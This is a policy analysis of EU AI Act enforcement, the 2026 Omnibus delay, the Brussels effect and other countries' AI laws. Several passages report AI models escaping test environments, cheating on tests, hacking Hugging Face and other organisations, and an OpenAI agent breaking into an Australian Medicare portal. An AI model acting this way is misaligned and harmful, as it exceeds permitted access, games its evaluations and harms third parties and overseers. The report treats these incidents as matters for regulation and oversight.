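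The test may not come soon. The first DMA fines came 13 months after gatekeepers had to comply, and the first DSA fine came about 27 months after the largest platforms had to. At a similar pace, the first fine on a developer of general-purpose models would come between September 2027 and November 2028, late in Trump's term.

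## Did US pressure weaken the EU AI Act?

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more to American frontier developers. The Commission is already using those rules to question OpenAI and Anthropic. US pressure may have contributed to the delay, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

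### What frontier developers must do

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk", also have safety duties, set out in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and manage risks, including those that arise during development. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

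Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents and answers by a deadline, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Draft procedural rules would also let it inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

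If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the European Commission's *Article 93* does not expressly require an evaluation for this. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

These requests are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show intent or negligence and hear the developer's side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

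### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect. That is a small staff to check the work of a dozen frontier developers. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several safety organisations and researchers asked EU leaders in November to build more capacity to verify developers' claims, because the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

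The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name. The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

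Security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic soon raised more urgent questions for the Commission. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, as saying on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

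In October Virkkunen announced requests to both companies. The AI Office had found that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The Commission has also asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

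Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because the law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. The Commission's case would be stronger if one of the models was already on sale in Europe, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's "flagship".

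The Commission took these steps while Washington was withholding relief on steel tariffs. A request for information is a small burden on a company, so it doesn't prove that the Commission would risk imposing a large fine. But if the Commission had been afraid to provoke Washington over AI, it probably would not have talked publicly about recalling American models.

### What the EU dropped, delayed and added

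The EU completely dropped one measure, an AI liability directive that the Commission had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally did so that October.

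Frontier developers gained less from this than it seems, because the EU had already revised its general law on defective products in 2024 to cover software, including AI. The revised law applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to property, but not, for example, discrimination by a hiring system.

The larger change was the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Until those dates, companies can sell these systems without the risk management and human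 oversight that the AI Act will require.

The Omnibus did not suspend any rule already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. It banned AI tools that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). On 2 August the EU began to apply new transparency rules requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

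### Do the dates fit?

| Date | Pressure from the US | Pressure within Europe | EU decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | | Draghi's report criticises the burden of EU technology rules | |
| Feb 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | | Commission announces the end of the liability directive |
| Apr 2025 | Letter against the code of practice | Standards bodies miss their deadline | |
| Jul 2025 | Negotiations on the trade deal | More than 40 companies ask for a two-year pause | Commission refuses a pause and publishes the code |
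| Aug 2025 | Trump's threat against digital rules | | Duties for general-purpose models start on time |
| Sep 2025 | | Draghi asks for a pause of the high-risk rules | |
| Nov 2025 | Lutnick's offer on steel (24 Nov) | France and Germany ask for a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules (18 Nov) | Commission proposes the Omnibus (19 Nov) |
| Apr–May 2026 | A senior US official complains about the DMA | | Parliament and member states agree on the Omnibus |
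| Jul–Aug 2026 | Trump announces an investigation of the EU | | Omnibus takes effect; enforcement for general-purpose models starts on time |

The closest match between US pressure and EU action came on 11 February 2025, when the Commission adopted the work programme that listed the liability directive for withdrawal on the same day as Vance's speech. The Commission prepares these programmes over weeks, so the speech can't have caused the decision. But Trump had already complained in January about European fines on American technology companies, and the Commission may have wanted to avoid a quarrel. Virkkunen denied at the time that the Commission was bowing to American pressure, but she would probably have denied it even if it were true.

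The US government's most specific demand on AI, made in its April 2025 letter opposing the code of practice, failed. The Commission published the code in July, about two months late, and the duties it explains took effect on schedule in August. The letter may still have influenced the code's wording.

The strongest evidence that the US influenced the Omnibus is a *Financial Times* report from early November 2025, before the Commission made its proposal. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules. The report doesn't establish that Washington asked for this particular delay, or that the Commission would have kept the old dates without US involvement.

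Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, makes the fullest case that practical problems were not the only reason for the delay. He points to three pieces of evidence:

- Reuters reported that the Commission proposed the delay after pushback from large technology companies.
- Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied tariff relief to changes in digital rules.
- Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, blamed the DMA in April 2026 for "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI.

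The first point is relevant, but lobbying by American companies is different from pressure by the US government. Large technology companies lobbied hard over the AI Act while Biden was president, and would have opposed the high-risk rules under any administration. Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission had proposed the delay, so it could at most have affected the later votes. Helberg complained about the DMA, which the EU has kept, so it seems unlikely that the EU delayed rules on recruitment software to satisfy him.

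Perugini concludes that public sources cannot determine how much external pressure mattered compared with practical problems. He also notes that the Google fine and Trump's reaction to it in July 2026 did not affect the Omnibus, whose text was already final.

### Reasons within Europe

Missing standards are the best documented cause of the delay. The AI Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, so companies need technical standards to know, for example, how accurate a medical system has to be. In May 2023, well before Trump returned to office, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025. As of June 2026 it had not formally approved any of them, and certification can take another 9 to 24 months, according to Perugini. If the standards had been ready in June 2026, the slowest manufacturers would have finished certification in June 2028, ten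 months after the old deadline for products and two months before the new one.

The design of the Commission's proposal also supports this explanation. It tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. If the Commission had meant the delay as a concession to Washington, it would have had little reason to allow an earlier start. Parliament and the member states later made the two deadlines fixed start dates.

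The Draghi report changed what European politicians were willing to say about regulation. It came out in September 2024, two months before Trump's election, and argued that complicated rules were holding back European technology companies. A year later, Draghi called for a pause of the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Two months after that, the Omnibus largely did what he had asked.

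European industry asked for a broader pause than the Commission later proposed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed one for the high-risk rules only. This suggests that it was responding partly to industry, although the Commission and industry could both cite the missing standards as a reason for delay.

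**Member states** had to approve the Omnibus, and several wanted it. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025. The day before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, France and Germany asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. They almost certainly knew about the proposal by then, so their request is better evidence that they agreed with it than that they caused it.

Draghi and the governments worried about Europe falling behind the United States, and US tariffs increased that worry. American policy could therefore have encouraged the delay without any US official asking for it. This would be an effect of US pressure, but it would not meet the EU's legal definition of economic coercion.

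### Why did the frontier rules keep their date?

The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, and so gave relief to the group with more European companies and voters. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have delayed the rules for general-purpose models first, since those fall mostly on American developers.

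The missing standards also mattered much less for frontier developers. Article 55 lets them rely on the code of practice until standards exist, and the code was ready. Their duties had already applied for months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the EU would have had to suspend rules in force to delay them. The Commission enforces these rules itself, whereas the high-risk rules depend mostly on national authorities, which many countries were late in choosing.

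The July 2026 disclosures can't have caused the decision to keep the date, because Parliament and the member states had agreed on the Omnibus in May. But the disclosures have made a later retreat harder, because a government that now proposed suspending the frontier rules would have to explain why it wanted less oversight just after AI agents had hacked several organisations.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the EU's choice of which rules to delay should count as evidence about what caused the Omnibus. Suppose someone initially thinks mainly American and mainly European causes are equally likely. The chance that the EU would delay the high-risk rules and keep the frontier rules on time might be 20 percent if the causes were mainly American and 70 percent if they were mainly European. The probability of mainly American causes then falls from 50 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about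 22 percent.

The 20 percent may be too low. American companies also sell recruitment and credit software, so they gained from the delay too. Washington may not have cared much about the frontier rules, since it has never threatened a tariff over them and most of the large American developers had accepted the code. Raising the 20 percent to 40 percent makes the result 36 percent. These numbers are guesses, but the evidence favours European causes unless Washington wanted the high-risk rules delayed more than the frontier rules.

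The liability directive is a less clear case. It would have exposed American developers to lawsuits, and no technical problem forced the Commission to drop it. But the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and the new law on defective products had weakened the argument for it. Dropping it was therefore already an easy decision, though American pressure may have contributed slightly.

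### Which documents would settle the question?

The most useful documents would be the Commission's internal drafts of the Omnibus from summer and autumn 2025, with dates and each department's comments. If the officials responsible for AI proposed the delay before the trade department got involved, American pressure probably had little effect. If the delay first appeared after a meeting with US officials, or if the trade department asked for it, the case for American influence would be much stronger.

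The records of Šefčovič's talks with Lutnick and Greer would show whether the Americans raised the high-risk rules and whether the EU offered to delay them in return for lower tariffs. For the liability directive, the relevant papers are the work programme documents from December 2024 to February 2025.

Journalists and researchers can request such documents under the EU's transparency law. But the law requires the Commission to refuse access if disclosure would harm international relations, and the Commission could easily make that claim about ongoing trade talks. The US government has its own notes of the same meetings. Congress could request them, and Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections.

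## Do European AI rules still spread to other countries?

The AI Act covers models and systems that companies sell or use in the EU. People elsewhere benefit only if developers apply the same standards in other markets or other governments pass similar laws. The EU hoped for both. When the Council adopted the Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes this statement as typically self-congratulatory.

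### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper of that name. *The Brussels Effect* argued that the EU can export its standards without treaties or other governments' cooperation. In the de facto form, companies adjust to EU rules to sell in Europe, then follow them elsewhere because one standard is cheaper than several. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them.

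Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions for the de facto effect, all of which must hold:

1. The market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. The government has the expertise and institutions to write rules and enforce them.
3. It chooses strict standards. If another country's rules are stricter, companies will follow those.
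4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Investors can take their money elsewhere, so financial rules spread less well.
5. Companies can't cheaply divide their production by market.

She thinks the fifth condition explains the most. The obstacle to dividing a product between markets can be legal. For example, two companies that merge can't stay separate in only one country. The obstacle can also be technical or economic, and some companies keep one standard because they don't want foreign customers to feel less protected than Europeans.

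Bradford describes the spread of EU rules as a peaceful form of power that needs no coercion. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues instead that the EU imposes its rules through conditions on market access, without any democratic say for the people affected. A condition for selling in Europe is not economic coercion by the EU's own definition, because it applies to companies and isn't meant to change another government's policy. EU privacy law comes closer to coercion, since the EU decides whether another country's privacy law is good enough for personal data to flow there freely. The AI Act has no such mechanism, so a government that ignores it loses nothing directly.

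### Is a frontier model one product?

Frontier models meet some of Bradford's conditions better than others. Europe's market is large, and American companies would give up a dominant position by leaving it. They can't escape the duties by training their models elsewhere, because the duties apply to any model sold in the EU. The EU's rules are also among the strictest, but California passed its own law for frontier developers in 2025, so not everything a developer does worldwide can be attributed to EU rules. Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the first four conditions, because the AI Office has few people to evaluate models.

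Whether the fifth condition is met depends on the duty. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) compares the cost of making a separate version for Europe with that of giving everyone the European version. In the paper, "early forking" means splitting a product at an early stage, for example by training a second model on different data. This is expensive, so a company that would have to do it is more likely to sell one version everywhere. A late fork, such as showing a different notice on the screen, costs very little.

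Suppose an EU rule makes a developer leave certain data out of training. A second training run for the rest of the world would cost $500 million, while selling the slightly weaker European version everywhere would cost $100 million in lost business, so the developer would sell only the European version. Now suppose another rule requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. Showing it only in Europe would cost $1 million, while showing it to everyone would cost $10 million because some people would stop using the product, so the developer would show it only in Europe.

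The developer can also leave. If it makes only $80 million in Europe, it does better to keep the model out of the EU than to lose $100 million elsewhere. A rule that a company can't confine to Europe therefore spreads only if the European market is worth more than the cost of following the rule worldwide. (All these figures are invented.)

| Duty | When the developer meets it | Can it stop at Europe's borders? |
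|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Mostly before release, on the model itself | Hardly, though the European release can come later |
| Protecting the model from theft | Wherever a copy is stored | No, because a thief would go to the weakest site |
| Publishing a summary of the training data | Once for each model | No, because anyone can read it |
| Safeguards against misuse | In training and in the software around the model | Partly |
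| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | After an incident | Yes |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | In the user interface | Yes |
| Obeying an order to withdraw a model | After the Commission's decision | Yes |

The duties that matter most for severe risks are mostly ones that a developer can't confine to Europe. If a company tests whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, the result applies in every market. But the law doesn't require the company to act on that result outside the EU. It could release the model in the United States first and in Europe a few months later, after finishing the tests and adding safeguards for European users. Those safeguards would do little for Europeans if someone used the unprotected American version to start an epidemic. The Commission might argue that such a split doesn't reduce the risk in Europe, but the most it can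 do is keep the model off the European market.

### A forecast from 2022

In an analysis published in August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. ChatGPT was released three months later, and the draft law at the time of their analysis had no duties for general-purpose models.

They expected the strongest de facto effect from the rules for high-risk systems, especially medical devices and software for managing workers. That prediction is still untested because the EU has delayed those rules. They were less sure about what they called foundation models, the forerunners of today's frontier models, but foresaw that the EU might regulate them too. Their argument about early forking has since become stronger. They cited an estimate that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million,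 so a separate version for Europe would now be far more expensive.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" was too optimistic about the spread of EU rules in two respects. It counted the EU's regulatory capacity as an advantage, but the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems are more than a year late. It also predicted that large AI companies would lobby other governments for EU-style laws so that competitors would face the same costs. American business groups have instead asked Washington to treat the AI Act as a trade barrier.

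They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU. That prediction was correct, but it left out the possibility that the United States would punish other countries for regulating. By 2025, *The Washington Effect*, a commentary hostile to EU tech regulation, was using the phrase for tariff threats.

### Who signed the code of practice?

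The code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter matters only for developers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

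xAI's choice shows which rules it minded most. It said that the other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company whose owner is fighting the EU in court over its platform rules was willing to accept its AI safety rules. Google signed everything but warned that the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

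Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code of practice. The accusation has some merit, because signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the underlying duties are compulsory whether or not a company signs, and one that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it meets them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

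The signatures show that most large American developers want to stay in Europe, but not that they follow the code elsewhere, because it is a guide to duties that apply only to models on the EU market. Developers probably handle testing and security in much the same way everywhere, since each has essentially one model to test and protect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks, with tests for dangerous capabilities, by May 2024, more than a year before the code existed. The code drew on practices like these, so the EU's approach to testing and security came partly from Californian companies.

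This makes the EU's influence smaller than the list of signatories suggests, but doesn't eliminate it. A company can weaken its own framework whenever a competitor gets ahead, but if it sells in Europe, it now has to keep testing for severe risks or face a fine. People in other countries also benefit from tests the company might otherwise have dropped. The Brussels effect on frontier safety may therefore be mostly that developers keep safety practices they would have abandoned, which is very hard to observe.

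Some effects are easier to see because the AI Act requires training-data summaries that researchers anywhere can read. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. This is a problem for the de facto effect, because many Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download. A developer that earns little in Europe has little to lose there by not complying, and its American competitors then have less reason to accept compliance costs that it avoids.

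### Which products came late or not at all?

European rules can also lead companies to treat Europe as a separate market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research centre GovAI, examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that 11 percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26 percent.

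GovAI tentatively blames regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets. The main cause seems to be data protection law, particularly its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Delays had also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

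Meta's record fits the third option in the example above. It gave away many of its models, so it earned little directly from releasing them in Europe and had less reason to accept legal risk. Its chatbot for WhatsApp and Instagram reached Europe 18 months after the United States. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

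The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has had a clearer effect on AI products than the AI Act. It delayed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, until spring 2025. In June 2026, Apple held back its new Siri AI from European iPhones and iPads and gave no release date. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the DMA (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). The EU blamed Apple (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

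Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of the DMA to spread poorly because companies could cheaply run their services differently in Europe and gained a lot from the practices it banned. The Siri case supports their prediction. It also means that the DMA, the law Washington attacks most, is less likely to change what American companies do at home than the AI safety rules Washington has mostly left alone.

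### How many companies follow the AI Act voluntarily?

Supporters of the Brussels effect point to a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of what 2,973 companies disclose about their use of AI. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies are the largest group among them. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, concludes from the same data that it may be too soon to dismiss the effect.

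Only 13 percent of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, or about 205 companies, cite the Act. About 96 of them are outside the EU (3 percent of the sample), including about 34 American companies. Many of these non-EU companies probably sell in Europe and have to follow the Act there anyway, so citing it doesn't show that they apply it at home. According to the study, the effect is "not yet broad-based" and is strongest where companies have a market reason to comply.

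### Have other governments copied the AI Act?

The table compares the AI laws and bills of five countries with the AI Act. The last column gives the approximate share of each country's goods exports that went to the United States in 2025, a measure of how exposed the country is to American tariffs.

| Country | Status | Shared with the EU | Left out | Exports to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses, labels for AI-generated content, safety duties above a computing threshold | Banned uses and large fines | 17% |
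| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | Risk classes, checks on high-risk systems, labels | Detailed safety duties for frontier developers | 30% |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Banned uses, a list of high-risk uses, duties for general-purpose models | Fines based on worldwide turnover | 11% |
| Canada | Bill died in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | No general AI law passed | 72% |
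| Japan | Law in force since 2025 | Very little | Binding duties for developers and fines | 19% |

**South Korea** has the closest thing to the EU's frontier rules. Its AI Basic Act, like the EU's AI Act, includes a requirement for a local representative. Its safety duties start at 10²⁶ computing operations, which is ten times the EU's figure and the same number President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI, so the EU was not South Korea's only model. South Korea's parliament passed the law in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his tariffs can't explain its small fines. The government decided later, during trade talks with Washington, not to impose fines in the first year, but South Korean start-ups had complained that they weren't ready, which gave it a domestic reason to wait.

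Vietnam is the best evidence that American pressure doesn't stop countries from passing AI laws. It depends more on the American market than South Korea does, yet it passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, less than two months after agreeing on the outline of a trade deal with Washington. The law is structured like the EU's, with stricter duties for riskier systems. But it promotes Vietnam's AI industry and puts little burden on American frontier developers, so Washington had less reason to object.

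**Brazil's** AI bill, which is separate from its digital competition bill, shows European influence more clearly than the others because Brazil first took a different approach. The lower house approved a short, permissive AI bill in 2021. The Senate then asked a group of legal experts for a new text, and they proposed risk categories and rights for people affected by AI decisions, much as the EU did. The bill limits fines to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, which is a trivial amount for Google.

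Brazil's Senate removed social network algorithms from the AI bill's list of high-risk systems before voting on it. The opposition and technology companies had wanted this change, and Trump was not yet in office. A year later, the lower house had not voted on the bill. The six grounds for the American tariff on Brazil do not include the bill, and the dispute over its copyright provisions is enough to explain the delay.

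**Canada** came close to following the EU. Its government proposed an AI law in 2022 and a year later suggested changes that would have brought the bill closer to the AI Act, including duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. In June 2025, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and argued that it was hard for the country to act alone when the United States and China did not want constraints.

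Solomon's argument is about American policy, not an American threat. If the largest developers' home country doesn't regulate them, a smaller country may reasonably doubt that its own rules will achieve much. Canada also dropped its digital services tax later that month, so its officials knew how damaging a dispute over technology could be. American pressure did not cause the bill to fail, but it could help explain why the government has not revived it.

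**Japan** chose a different model in its 2025 law, which sets up a government body for AI strategy and asks companies to cooperate but imposes no fines. Officials can investigate harmful uses and publish what they find. Japan had relied on voluntary AI guidelines for years and wanted to attract developers, so US pressure is a poor explanation for its light rules. Washington has complained about Japan's subsidies for domestic AI, which the law is meant to encourage.

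Parts of the AI Act have spread into other countries' laws, mainly its risk categories and labels. Its safety duties for frontier developers have spread much less. Of the five countries, only South Korea has such duties in force, and its fines are too small to matter to a frontier developer.

### Contained by Washington, or fading in Europe?

CSIS thinks US trade deals can limit the spread of EU-style rules only in small economies. There is direct evidence that Washington wants to stop other countries from copying the EU. CEPA reported that when USTR threatened European service companies in December 2025, it said it would take "a similar approach" to other countries that follow an "EU-style strategy". CEPA expected that countries considering such rules might hesitate.

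The threat concerned taxes, fines and platform rules, and CSIS's argument, which is about laws like the DMA, fits AI laws less well. Nine countries had signed reciprocal trade agreements by March 2026, but none of the five in the table was among them, so the clauses in those agreements can't explain what the five did. South Korea let its AI law take effect five weeks after USTR's warning. Market size doesn't predict the outcome either, since Japan's economy is far larger than Vietnam's but Vietnam's law is closer to the EU's.

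Exposure to American tariffs explains the differences among the five countries only slightly better. Brazil is the least exposed and has the bill that most resembles the European rules, while Canada is the most exposed and has no AI law. But Vietnam doesn't fit this pattern, and Canada's bill died before the US pressure began.

Other writers look for the causes in Europe. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* attributes the EU's retreat to both worries about competitiveness and a "Washington Pull" towards lighter rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* adds that the EU is beginning to doubt whether the DMA has worked, since Google still has 87 percent of the European search market. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, also points to a change outside Europe. When the EU wrote its privacy law, most countries saw themselves as users of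 American services, but many now want their own AI models and companies, so they worry about burdening them. This explanation fits Japan, Canada and South Korea better than American pressure does.

The EU's delay of its high-risk rules probably also affects whether other countries copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish governments that imitate an EU law before anyone knows its results from those that wait and learn from it. Governments that wait will have no results from the high-risk rules to learn from until at least 2028, while those that imitate the rules now have to explain to their own companies why they should follow rules that European companies don't yet have to.

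American and European causes can also strengthen each other. *The Washington Effect* argues that US pressure works when it meets opposition inside the EU, as with network fees. The same may be true of AI laws elsewhere, because a minister who already doubts that one is worth the trouble will find it easier to drop if it might also cause a dispute with Washington. Such a decision would leave no public trace, so the lack of documented pressure in the five countries is only moderate evidence that there was none.

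Current evidence suggests that domestic priorities and Europe's own hesitation explain more of the limited spread of AI laws than US trade pressure does. At a rough guess, US pressure accounts for less than a quarter of the effect. This could change quickly. Washington has had little to block so far because no large economy outside the EU has yet tried to pass safety requirements for frontier AI with heavy fines.

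Bradford (2025) is more hopeful about Europe's influence. She argues that the American retreat from AI governance gives Europe a chance to lead, if it doesn't abandon its rules out of fear or to appease Washington. Other governments will soon be able to see how the AI Act works in practice. If the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic lead to binding safety commitments, and both companies keep selling in Europe, a government elsewhere could copy the frontier rules with some confidence that they work. Few governments will want to copy them if the cases drag on for years or end under pressure from the White House.

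## What can a country demand of an AI developer based in the United States?

A government that copies the EU's rules for frontier developers still has to make American companies obey them. It can't send inspectors to San Francisco, and American courts generally don't collect other governments' fines. Its power comes from what the developer has or wants in the country, such as staff, paying users or permission to build a data centre. US trade pressure matters only for demands that the country could otherwise enforce. The table lists six demands, from the easiest to enforce to the hardest.

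| Demand | What gives the country a hold | Can the developer refuse? | Is US government help needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Revenue, local staff | Seldom worth it | No |
| Incident reports | Revenue, evidence from victims | It can keep quiet about what only it knows | Sometimes, to get evidence held in the US |
| Testing before release | Permission to sell | Yes, by releasing elsewhere first | No, unless US export controls cover the model |
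| Changes to a deployed model | Local users and revenue | Hardly, if a local setting is enough; easily, if it must retrain the model | No |
| Withdrawal from the market | Control over local sales | Hardly, except for models people can download | No |
| Limits on training | Data centres in the country, if any | Yes, by training elsewhere | Yes |

### Information and incident reports

Answering a regulator's questions takes little effort, so a developer with many customers in a country will usually do it. The regulator can also get information from other people. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes three channels that the European Commission has opened: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for people who work with AI developers.

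Incident reporting is harder to enforce because often only the developer knows that something happened, as Australia learned in 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

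OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

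Australia already requires companies to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours. If that deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would have cut the 83-day delay by less than a third. For most of the delay, OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusion, so Australia would also have needed a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents.

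OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed older training and test runs after another incident. In July, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Stan reported that they had escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on their test. Without the Hugging Face incident, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach much later or not at all.

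Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. The Act's duty to report serious incidents was not yet enforceable, and it may not cover models being tested. Australia had no AI law. Neither gap has an obvious link to American tariffs. The EU chose its own timetable and definitions, and there is no public sign that Washington stopped Australia from requiring incident reports.

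A reporting duty works only if developers expect to lose more by hiding an incident than by disclosing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosure would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and that a hidden incident has a 10 percent chance of coming out anyway. If it did, the developer would lose the same business and also pay a fine. The fine would have to exceed $180 million to make disclosure the better choice. If whistleblowers and better monitoring of government websites raised the chance of discovery to 40 percent, a fine of just over $30 million would be enough. A government worried about Washington's reaction should therefore spend money on finding incidents so that it can rely on smaller fines, since large ones have drawn some of Trump's sharpest threats.

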